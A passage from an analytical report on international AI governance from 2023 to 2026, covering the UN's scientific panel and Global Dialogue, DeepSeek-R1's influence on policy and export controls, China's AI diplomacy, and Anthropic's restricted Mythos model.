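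The seven states were the members of the G7. The count covered only agreements outside the UN, such as the OECD Principles and the Bletchley Declaration, so it left out UNESCO's almost universal Recommendation. It is a good measure of who was missing from the smaller groups, but it overstates how little those 118 countries took part in AI governance overall.

The advisers made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards, a network for training officials and researchers, a global fund, a framework for sharing data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. They did not recommend an agency with inspection powers, though they thought one might become necessary if the risks grew. They had chosen the IPCC, the weakest of the three models Guterres had mentioned in the Security Council.

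### Two resolutions and a compact

While the advisers were still working, the two leading AI powers each led their own General Assembly resolution. The United States led Resolution 78/265 of 21 March 2024, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, a phrase also used in the title of Biden's executive order. It had more than 120 co-sponsors. China led Resolution 78/311 of 1 July, on helping developing countries build skills and infrastructure for AI, which had more than 140.

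Kerry and colleagues note that each power supported the other's resolution, but they see both texts as signs that the two governments were competing for influence in low- and middle-income countries. An Assembly resolution of this kind is not binding, so each government could support the other's at little risk. Still, the American text was also about development, which suggests that Washington knew it needed to address the subject to win a majority in the Assembly.

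Heads of state and government adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024. They agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and to start a global dialogue. They also asked Guterres for options for voluntary funding of AI skills in developing countries, but did not create a fund. Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington calls the panel the direct product of the Advisory Body's recommendation. The idea probably did come from the Advisory Body, but its final report was published only three days before the summit, so the diplomats must have worked mostly from the interim report of December 2023 and from conversations with the advisers.

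| Date | Step | How states decided | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | Resolution 78/265, led by the United States | Without a vote | Encouraged safe AI for sustainable development |
| 1 July 2024 | Resolution 78/311, led by China | Without a vote | Called for help with skills and infrastructure |
| 22 September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Consensus | Promised a panel and a dialogue |
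| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 | Without a vote | Set the mandates of both |
| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the panel | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions | Named 40 members |

### The Scientific Panel

States needed another eleven months to agree on the details, with Spain and Costa Rica leading the negotiations. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), adopted as Resolution 79/325, gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research and publish one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs when they see a need. The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may tell governments that a danger is growing but not which law to pass.

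The Secretary-General holds an open call and proposes 40 candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff may not serve, and every candidate must disclose conflicts of interest. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

The panel's independence was the hardest question, according to Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries and wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to have light oversight of the panel's administration and a larger role in nominations. Richer countries rejected any channel through which governments might influence the panel. Both sides wanted to keep the large technology companies out, though four of the forty members work mainly for American ones.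 States could not agree on working procedures, so the panel has to write its own. At the IPCC, by contrast, a plenary of all member governments sets the procedures and approves the summaries for policymakers.

The panel and the dialogue are not allowed to deal with military AI. In June 2025 the second revision of the draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), mentioned only that the Compact itself concerned the non-military domain. By the fourth revision in July, negotiators had explicitly extended the limit to the activities of both new bodies, and the wording remained in the final text. This is an odd outcome for a process that gained much of its momentum in the Security Council, where Guterres had spoken at length about autonomous weapons and nuclear command. But states discuss those subjects elsewhere, and the major military powers would hardly have accepted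 a panel that examined their arsenals.

The United States let the resolution pass without a vote in August 2025, though it could easily have asked for one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that at the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it.

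By February 2026 the United States had hardened its position. When Guterres presented his list of panel members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, the American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who, it said, helped to run a state-owned bank. Newsday reported that America's allies voted in favour, along with Russia, China and many developing countries. The 117 votes in favour show broad support, but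 some 72 states did not vote.

The panel first met in March 2026 and elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate. On 1 July, it released a preliminary report covering seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety (UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The panel warned that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm, and that clear evidence may come too late for governments to act on it. A full report is due in 2027.

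Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises the report's definition of AI for leaving out the people who design and train the systems. He traces a gradual shift towards this omission in official definitions since 2019 and fears that later policies will repeat it. He also quotes a passage from the same report that attributes most harm to design and deployment decisions, so the panel had not overlooked the companies. His worry is more reasonable as a point about law, because legislators copy definitions, such as the OECD's, far more often than findings.

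### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual conference of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments and other groups attend, but they do not negotiate a binding text. The panel presents its report, and two co-chairs write a summary. The Assembly gave neither the panel nor the Dialogue its own budget. The Secretariat supports both "within existing resources", and the Assembly encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions.

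The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with Estonia and El Salvador as co-chairs. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 people. Both country counts are roughly six times the number of countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration.

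The summary is the session's main product. Its recurring themes are the gap between countries with and without AI, skills and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children, and international cooperation. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the event as a rare opportunity when other channels for cooperation are shrinking. This description is fair, since the meeting's value will depend on what follows.

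The dialogue's second session will be held in New York in 2027. Before or after it, the co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a review of the Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when states may also decide whether to continue the panel and the dialogue. The review will be an early test of Downs's observation that new bodies usually outlive public interest.

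### From frontier models to computing power

The agenda changed a great deal between Bletchley and the General Assembly. Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, Resolution 79/325 does not mention frontier or general-purpose models, or catastrophic risk. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" systems are the first of seven subjects for the dialogue, but the stated overall purpose is to advance the UN's development goals and close digital divides. The other subjects include open-source software and models, and developing countries' access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills.

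Part of the explanation is that the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN, has 134 members, more than two thirds of the General Assembly. In August 2025, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the group, demanded the "full inclusion of developing countries" in shaping AI governance and warned that the bloc's flexibility in the negotiations did not mean it had dropped its demand for help with skills. In Geneva a year later, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement by the South Centre, an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries, still called for financing and measurable progress.

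These governments also face a different problem from Britain's. According to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026), the panel found that two countries hold roughly 90 percent of the computing power behind the leading systems. A ministry with no frontier developer to regulate and no computing centre for running tests gains little from an agreement on pre-deployment testing. It may reasonably worry more that its citizens will pay foreign companies for a technology that works badly in their languages. China has consistently supported these demands and has also proposed a separate world organisation for AI cooperation.

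Developing countries were concerned about risk as well as access. In the Security Council in 2023, Mozambique spoke of possible catastrophic outcomes and wanted an intergovernmental agreement to govern and monitor AI. Ecuador called autonomous weapons an existential challenge. The new bodies could not take up Ecuador's concern because they were barred from military subjects, but the scientific panel raised severe risks from civilian models again. Its preliminary report is closer in spirit to the Bletchley summit than anything in the resolution that created the panel.

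### What the releases changed at the UN

The advisory body comes close to a natural test of ChatGPT's effect. Guterres announced his plan for it almost thirty months before ChatGPT's release but carried it out only afterward, within eleven months. The COVID-19 pandemic and slow consultations may explain part of the delay, but the contrast is still striking, and his remarks to the Security Council and at the body's launch also suggest that ChatGPT had an effect.

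The content of the UN's response, however, closely matches the complaints that Guterres had made in 2020. In 2025 the Assembly created a panel with balanced geographic representation and a dialogue open to every state, and it promised support for skills. Most of this could have followed from the Roadmap even if nobody had released a chatbot.

The main addition is the scientific panel, which is not in the Roadmap or among the May 2023 brief's proposals. The releases probably helped by persuading governments that the technology was changing faster than they could follow. But the UN was reviving an old proposal, since France and Canada had wanted an IPCC for AI in 2018.

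Other causes also shaped the UN's response. The Summit of the Future gave negotiators a deadline unrelated to AI. Rivalry between Washington and Beijing produced two resolutions when one might have been enough. The G7 process and the Bletchley summit gave excluded states a reason to want their own forum, so some of the releases' influence on the UN was indirect. Without ChatGPT and its successors, states would very likely still have adopted a Compact in 2024 with some paragraphs on AI, and perhaps created an advisory body. A Security Council meeting in 2023 and a 40-member scientific panel by 2026 seem much less likely.

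This pace was normal for the UN. Its AI panel first met a little over three years after ChatGPT's launch, and its permanent committee on outer space first met about four years after Sputnik.

### Is a universal forum too slow?

Guterres argued in 2023 that AI needs a universal approach because powerful models are already widely available and can cross borders almost without a trace. A rule that binds only the G7 does not apply to developers or criminals elsewhere. Fairness is another argument for a universal approach, since models affect people in countries whose governments had no say in their release. Many states also have no AI safety institute, so a free scientific report with no company or foreign government behind it may be the best advice they can get.

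Kerry and colleagues, writing six months before the Assembly set up the panel, called efforts to centralise AI governance "premature and ill-suited" to the technology. They prefer a network of overlapping groups, in which some can fail without stopping the rest. They also argue that a body with more members has less common ground, and that China and the United States will cooperate only narrowly at the UN. They think the two countries must agree first on limits on military AI, for instance, and others can join later.

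The panel's own figures show how hard it is to keep up with AI. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports the panel's finding that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. If that continues, complexity would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports. Over a six-year cycle like the IPCC's, it would grow more than a thousandfold even at the slower rate, and the report would describe technology no longer in use.

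The 2025 resolution provided for annual reports and allowed briefs in between because its drafters anticipated this problem. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published the first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on 21 September, within months of the security incident it examined. Oweke points out that these faster briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

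The objection about speed is therefore stronger against a world regulator, which the UN did not build, than against a panel and a conference. A scientific summary can be useful when it is a few months old, but a decision on whether a company may release a model cannot wait for the next session in Geneva. Kerry and colleagues' political point is harder to answer, because most leading developers are American and the US government voted against the panel. The UN can therefore inform other countries about frontier models but has very little power to restrain the companies that build them.

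## Did DeepSeek-R1 turn the agenda from safety to competition?

The summits and safety institutes of 2023 and 2024 rested on the assumption that a handful of mostly American companies built the frontier models, so agreements with those companies would cover most of the field. That was nearly true at the time. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, a model close to the best American ones, and published its weights. Three weeks later, at the Paris summit, leaders spoke more about investment and national champions than about catastrophic risk. This turn towards competition had begun before R1, though R1 did change what governments did about apps and open models.

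### What was new about R1

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 had worked this way since 2024 but hid the steps from users, whereas R1 showed them. DeepSeek trained R1 largely on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model tried each problem several times, a program scored the attempts, and training made the better-than-average ones more likely. Over many rounds, the model learned to reason at greater length and check its own work. DeepSeek published the method and released the weights under a licence that allows almost any use.

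Taboga reports in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) that R1 roughly matched o1 on mathematical and scientific tests. DeepSeek also charged far less, at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, against $15 and $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. R1 was cheaper partly because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at each step. Because the weights were public, any company with enough chips could offer the same model and compete on price.

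The best-known cost figure for R1, $5.576 million, is actually for training V3, the general model on which R1 was built. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and calculated the figure by multiplying nearly 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It excluded earlier research, trial runs, salaries and the purchase of the chips. A later peer-reviewed paper put the cost of the reinforcement-learning stage that turned V3 into R1 at about $294,000. For comparison, Stanford's AI Index estimated the computing cost of GPT-4 at about $79 million and that of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at $170 million.

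Those estimates also cover only computing, so the comparison is fairer than many critics allowed. But DeepSeek supplied most of its own numbers, and Taboga notes that later analyses cast doubt on them. OpenAI also said that Chinese rivals had used its models' output to build their own. If DeepSeek did so, R1's ability depended partly on work that OpenAI had paid for.

### The market fall and the first official statements

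Markets hardly moved on the day of the release. They fell a week later, on 27 January, after DeepSeek's free app became the most downloaded in Apple's US App Store. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, lost 17 percent of its value, or almost $600 billion. A semiconductor index fell 9.1 percent and the S&P 500 fell 1.5 percent. Taboga presents these figures without treating them as a measure of R1's effect, because companies were also reporting their earnings that week.

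Investors seem to have expected cheaper models to reduce demand for chips, but Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. It grew because people used AI much more as it became cheaper, and because reasoning models need more computation for each task.

V3's cost had been public for a month before the popular app and the stock market fall made the news impossible for politicians to miss. ChatGPT followed a similar delay, since GPT-3.5 had existed for most of a year before OpenAI gave it a chat interface. The market fall also did measurable harm to an identifiable group, shareholders. Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires such harm, and ChatGPT's launch had mostly lacked it. The shareholders' losses suggested that AI was more a competition to win than a danger to control.

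President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry and said that cheaper AI could be a good thing. The next day, his press secretary said the National Security Council was examining the security implications. Australia's science minister, Ed Husic, advised caution about the app because of unanswered questions about data and privacy. China's premier, Li Qiang, had already invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting of experts and business leaders on 20 January, before most foreign officials had heard of the company.

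### Restrictions on the app

Data protection authorities acted first, as Italy's Garante had with ChatGPT. The Garante asked DeepSeek on 28 January what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The companies behind the app replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, by which time the app had disappeared from the Apple and Google stores in Italy. The order came ten days after R1's release, whereas the Garante had taken four months to act against ChatGPT.

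South Korea's privacy regulator persuaded DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app in mid-February, and the app returned in late April after the company made changes. The European Data Protection Board widened its ChatGPT task force to cover AI enforcement in general and planned a quick-response team for urgent cases. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as unlawful.

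Governments also restricted DeepSeek on their own devices. Taiwan told public bodies not to use DeepSeek at the end of January, Texas banned it from state devices at about the same time, and Australia removed it from federal systems on 4 February. The Czech government followed in July. Officials mostly said they acted because DeepSeek stored data in China, where companies must by law cooperate with state intelligence services.

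R1's release clearly caused these measures, which name the company's products and address a risk that hardly anyone had discussed in connection with chatbots before. But they applied only to the app and the company's own service, not to the published weights. Microsoft and Amazon both offered R1 on their own cloud services by the end of January 2025, so a customer could use the model without sending anything to China. A privacy regulator had no particular objection to that. A government worried about the model itself, such as its weak safeguards or censored answers on Chinese politics, had no comparable tool, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model.

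### Did R1 show that chip export controls had failed?

The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The first rules set limits on both a chip's speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its leading H100 chip with slower connections, and legally sold it in China until Washington tightened the rules in October 2023. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

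Opponents of export controls saw R1 as proof that the controls did not work, because a Chinese company had nearly matched OpenAI with weakened hardware. Scarcity may have helped by forcing its engineers to economise. Taboga cites technical commentary that attributes R1's low cost partly to ingenuity under export controls. Opponents also argued that the controls deprived American chipmakers of revenue and gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company stood to gain from looser controls, made much the same case in May 2025 and called the policy a failure.

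Supporters of the export controls replied that R1 was weak evidence about the controls then in force, since DeepSeek had trained on chips that were legal when Nvidia sold them. Some suspected that DeepSeek also had better chips. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) cites a claim by Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 H100s that it could not discuss. Wang offered no proof. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, argued that month that costs had been falling fast everywhere and that V3's cost was roughly in line with the trend. More efficient methods also help whoever has the most chips, because they can copy the methods and apply them on a larger scale.

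Their best evidence came from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

Later events mostly support the view that chips remained the constraint. When Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released its large Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it had to pause new subscriptions because demand exceeded its capacity to run the model, according to Taboga. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits the controls with helping to keep OpenAI and Anthropic in the lead, though Chinese companies keep finding ways around the controls. This does not answer the opponents' long-term worry about Huawei, because the controls could hold China back for several years and still help to create a chip industry that eventually makes them useless.

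R1 gave both camps a new example but did not move American policy in a consistent direction. Biden's government had issued its last and broadest chip rule a week before R1 appeared, and Trump's government dropped it in May 2025. Washington blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December it agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Yet licensing for China became stricter overall in 2025, according to a summary of the American export bureau's annual report in 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from a government centre in Shenzhen. Trade negotiations and lobbying by chipmakers explain these reversals better than any model release.

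### New programmes for domestic AI

Several governments announced large AI programmes within weeks of R1's release, but the timing is poor evidence that they were responding to it. Britain published its AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025, a week before the release. Trump presented Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, on 21 January, when hardly anyone in politics was discussing DeepSeek. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that builds open models for European languages, was announced in early February. The press described it as Europe's alternative to DeepSeek, but its partners had applied for EU funding the year before.

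The largest European announcement at the Paris summit was InvestAI, launched by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. It was meant to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large computing centres called gigafactories. Private investors had separately pledged three quarters of the total. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness had called for investment on this scale in September 2024, and that December the Commission had selected the first sites for "AI factories", a smaller version of the gigafactories. President Emmanuel Macron announced nearly €110 billion of private investment in France, much of it from the United Arab Emirates and a Canadian investment company. Negotiations for these deals must have begun before R1's release three weeks earlier.

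The evidence for R1's influence is stronger in India. The government had approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, mainly to buy computing power. On 30 January 2025 the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, invited proposals for an Indian foundation model, pointed to DeepSeek's low costs, and said that India would run DeepSeek's models on its own servers. R1 had made the project look affordable. A year later Sarvam AI, one of the companies the government chose, presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters at the Delhi summit.

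### Was the Paris summit already about competition?

France had been planning the AI Action Summit since 2024, with five themes: AI in the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety came under trust, so the organisers had reduced it to part of one theme well before DeepSeek released R1.

American policy also changed for reasons unrelated to R1. The Republican Party's platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's Executive Order 14110, and Trump did so on 20 January 2025, coincidentally the day DeepSeek released R1. On 23 January, four days before investors reacted to R1, he signed a replacement that made American "dominance" in AI the goal.

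The industry's language had also been changing. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analysed 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, coding each sentence for signs of excessive trust in technology, such as the claim that progress is inevitable or that every social problem has a technical solution. Such language generally increased after ChatGPT's launch, although the executives also became more divided. The sample is small and the coding depends on one researcher's judgment, but the result fits the other evidence that enthusiasm was growing before 2025.

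Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. It drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, compared with about 150 people at Bletchley. Nine governments and several foundations and companies backed Current AI, a new foundation for public-interest AI that started with $400 million. Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They supported wider access, open and trustworthy systems, less concentrated markets, good outcomes for workers and less environmental harm. The statement contained no new duties for developers of frontier models, although companies had promised in Seoul to publish their safety frameworks before this meeting.

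The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit text. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and told other countries not to cooperate with "authoritarian regimes" on AI. The British government had almost the opposite complaint, that the text offered too little on global governance and national security. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

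| Change | What came before R1 | Likely effect of R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Executive Order 14110 | Campaign promise of 2024 | None |
| Name and themes of the Paris summit | French plans of 2024 | None |
| Investment pledges in Paris | Draghi report; first AI factories | Made them more urgent and easier to sell |
| Indian foundation models | A programme to buy computing power | Brought them forward |
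| Bans on the DeepSeek app | Privacy law and security rules | Direct cause |
| American support for open-weight models | Cautious monitoring | Probably large |

The last row concerns a change in the content of US policy on open models. Biden's order had asked officials to study the risks and benefits of publishing model weights, and in July 2024 they recommended monitoring the field without restricting it. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open models, citing their "geostrategic value", since other countries might otherwise build on Chinese ones. This new argument is hard to explain without DeepSeek. OpenAI published open-weight models two weeks after the plan.

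Without R1, the Paris summit would still have focused on action and investment, and the United States would very probably still have refused to sign. But R1 made the competitive argument more convincing, especially in Europe, where leaders could point to a company that had nearly caught up with limited resources. Macron told the summit that Europe was "back in the race" and had to simplify its rules.

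### What Delhi agreed and what comes next

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the first held in a developing country. More than 100 countries sent delegations, and over 20 heads of state or government attended. The programme had three pillars (People, Planet and Progress) and seven working groups, including one on safe and trusted AI. Because an exhibition with more than 300 exhibitors ran alongside it, critics complained that the summit looked more like a trade fair than a meeting on governance.

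The New Delhi Declaration won wider support than the Paris statement. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations endorsed it, including the United States, Britain and China. They agreed to work voluntarily on access to computing power, skills and the use of AI for development. The voluntary terms made the declaration easy to accept, even for an American delegation whose leader, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government totally rejected "global governance of AI". Frontier developers also made voluntary promises, mainly to publish data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. These promises are much milder than the Seoul commitments, which could require a company to withhold a model.

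R1 visibly but indirectly influenced the Delhi summit. Indian ministers wanted "frugal, sovereign and scalable" AI, and DeepSeek was the best example of frugal AI. However, the summit's emphasis on development came from the choice of India as host and from demands that developing countries had been making at the UN since before R1.

### How China uses open models in diplomacy

China was making its case on AI to developing countries before R1. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and China led the UN General Assembly's resolution on AI skills and infrastructure in July 2024. But until 2025 it had no model that many foreigners wanted. With R1, China could back its case with a model that a ministry or university abroad could download, adapt to its own language and run without paying an American company.

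In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Li Qiang presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan that included support for open-source AI and for countries with little computing power. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. The conference takes place every July, so the plan's release three days after Trump's AI Action Plan is weak evidence that it was a response.

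The contrast became sharper in June 2026, when China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited every country to join the planned organisation while the G7, meeting in France, discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) describes this as two systems taking shape, with China offering cheap or free models. The American order that restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models helped China's case by giving other governments a concrete reason to fear depending on the United States.

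On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Neither account names a G7 member. Guterres attended the signing and the next day called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, as reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

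In that headline, China's state news agency overlooks the older Global Partnership on AI, although the partnership was never an independent organisation with its own founding agreement. The new body's broad stated aims are to promote cooperation and to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Guterres's remark also helps clarify R1's role. The plan for an organisation grew out of a Chinese policy that predates R1, and R1 made membership more attractive.

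It is less certain how much a poorer country gains from free weights. Taboga points out that running a model also takes chips, specialist staff, monitoring and a way to test the results, so only a minority of users can turn published weights into a working service. The price advantage may also not last. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on the day of the signing ceremony in Shanghai and charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, well above the prices of other Chinese models.

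Foreign demand for Chinese models has still grown. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to many different models, the closed models of the four largest American laboratories handled 64 percent of traffic in the week R1 appeared and 23 percent in July 2026. Their traffic grew almost fortyfold over that period, but total traffic on OpenRouter grew even faster. OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most, so the figures exaggerate the change. Some of the competing models also come from outside China.

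### China's draft export controls

By the summer of 2026, the Chinese government was having doubts about letting companies share their models so freely. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. The Trivium China Podcast described Beijing restricting the spread of China's open models abroad while Washington restricted their entry into the US.

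On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's export-control catalogue. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would ban the export of 14 and require permission for the other 26. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and of AI agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work.

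The limits for general-purpose models are more relevant to DeepSeek and its rivals. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains that a model's core technology would need permission if the model used at least 10^26 FLOP of computation, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. Biden's executive order had used the same computation threshold.

The exemptions are broad. Foreigners could still use even restricted models through websites, apps and APIs, because the ministries count this as a service, not a transfer of technology. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would also be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simpler licences. 荣 concludes that the rules would not hold back DeepSeek's V4 Pro or the open version of Kimi K3. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than two trillion parameters, but it is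 closed, so it could not use the exemption for public technology. The draft would mainly affect companies that sell or license unpublished technology abroad, or install unpublished models on foreign servers.

Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that Chinese officials describe the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. 荣 attributes much of the push to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. AsiaOne also cites a fear of cyberattacks, heightened by the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Neither explanation depends on R1, though the model's success had shown how valuable Chinese models could be.

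Competition had not pushed safety off the agenda entirely. In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) had interpreted the plans for these talks as a sign that the rivalry was extending to the rules themselves, since both governments were also tightening their control of frontier AI. Both interpretations can be true, because each government wants to limit accidents and misuse and also to decide who gets its best models.

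The ministries gave the public until 15 November to comment on the draft, but required exporters to register certain transfers from the day of publication. A social media account linked to state television announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). DeepSeek had not needed to register before releasing R1. Beijing exempts models that are already public, but it could not have enforced the rules on them anyway, because copies are on computers all over the world. Registration lets it examine future models while it can still prevent their release.

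## What happens when the most capable models are withheld or restricted?

Until 2026, companies usually released their best models to the public and governments reacted. That spring, Anthropic withheld a model on its own initiative. In June, the US government forced it to take two others offline, and OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Foreign governments, which had spent three years discussing what advanced models might do, now also had to ask whether they would be allowed to use them.

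| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview for selected organisations; American bank chiefs meet at the Treasury |
| 12–14 April | The head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and a senior colleague warn about AI and cyberattacks |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
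| 12 June | The Commerce Department demands export licences; Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 17 June | G7 leaders meet AI executives in Evian, France |
| 26 June | Commerce allows Mythos 5 for listed organisations; OpenAI shows GPT-5.6 to a small group |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
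| 3 August | An official confirms that the review framework is final |

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company attributes this ability to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. If that is right, other developers' models will gain the same ability simply by getting better at programming.

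Within a few weeks the model had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

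Defenders can use this ability to repair software and attackers can use it to break in, so it matters a great deal who has it first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. The company said it did not plan to release the model generally. It wanted to develop stronger safeguards first and test them on a less dangerous model.

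Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepted the reasoning for restricting the model in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, published on the day of the announcement. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June and that the company was adding about 150 organisations.

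Restricted access later became a permanent arrangement. In October Anthropic replaced the original scheme with three tiers, for which security professionals can apply.

### Why central banks reacted first

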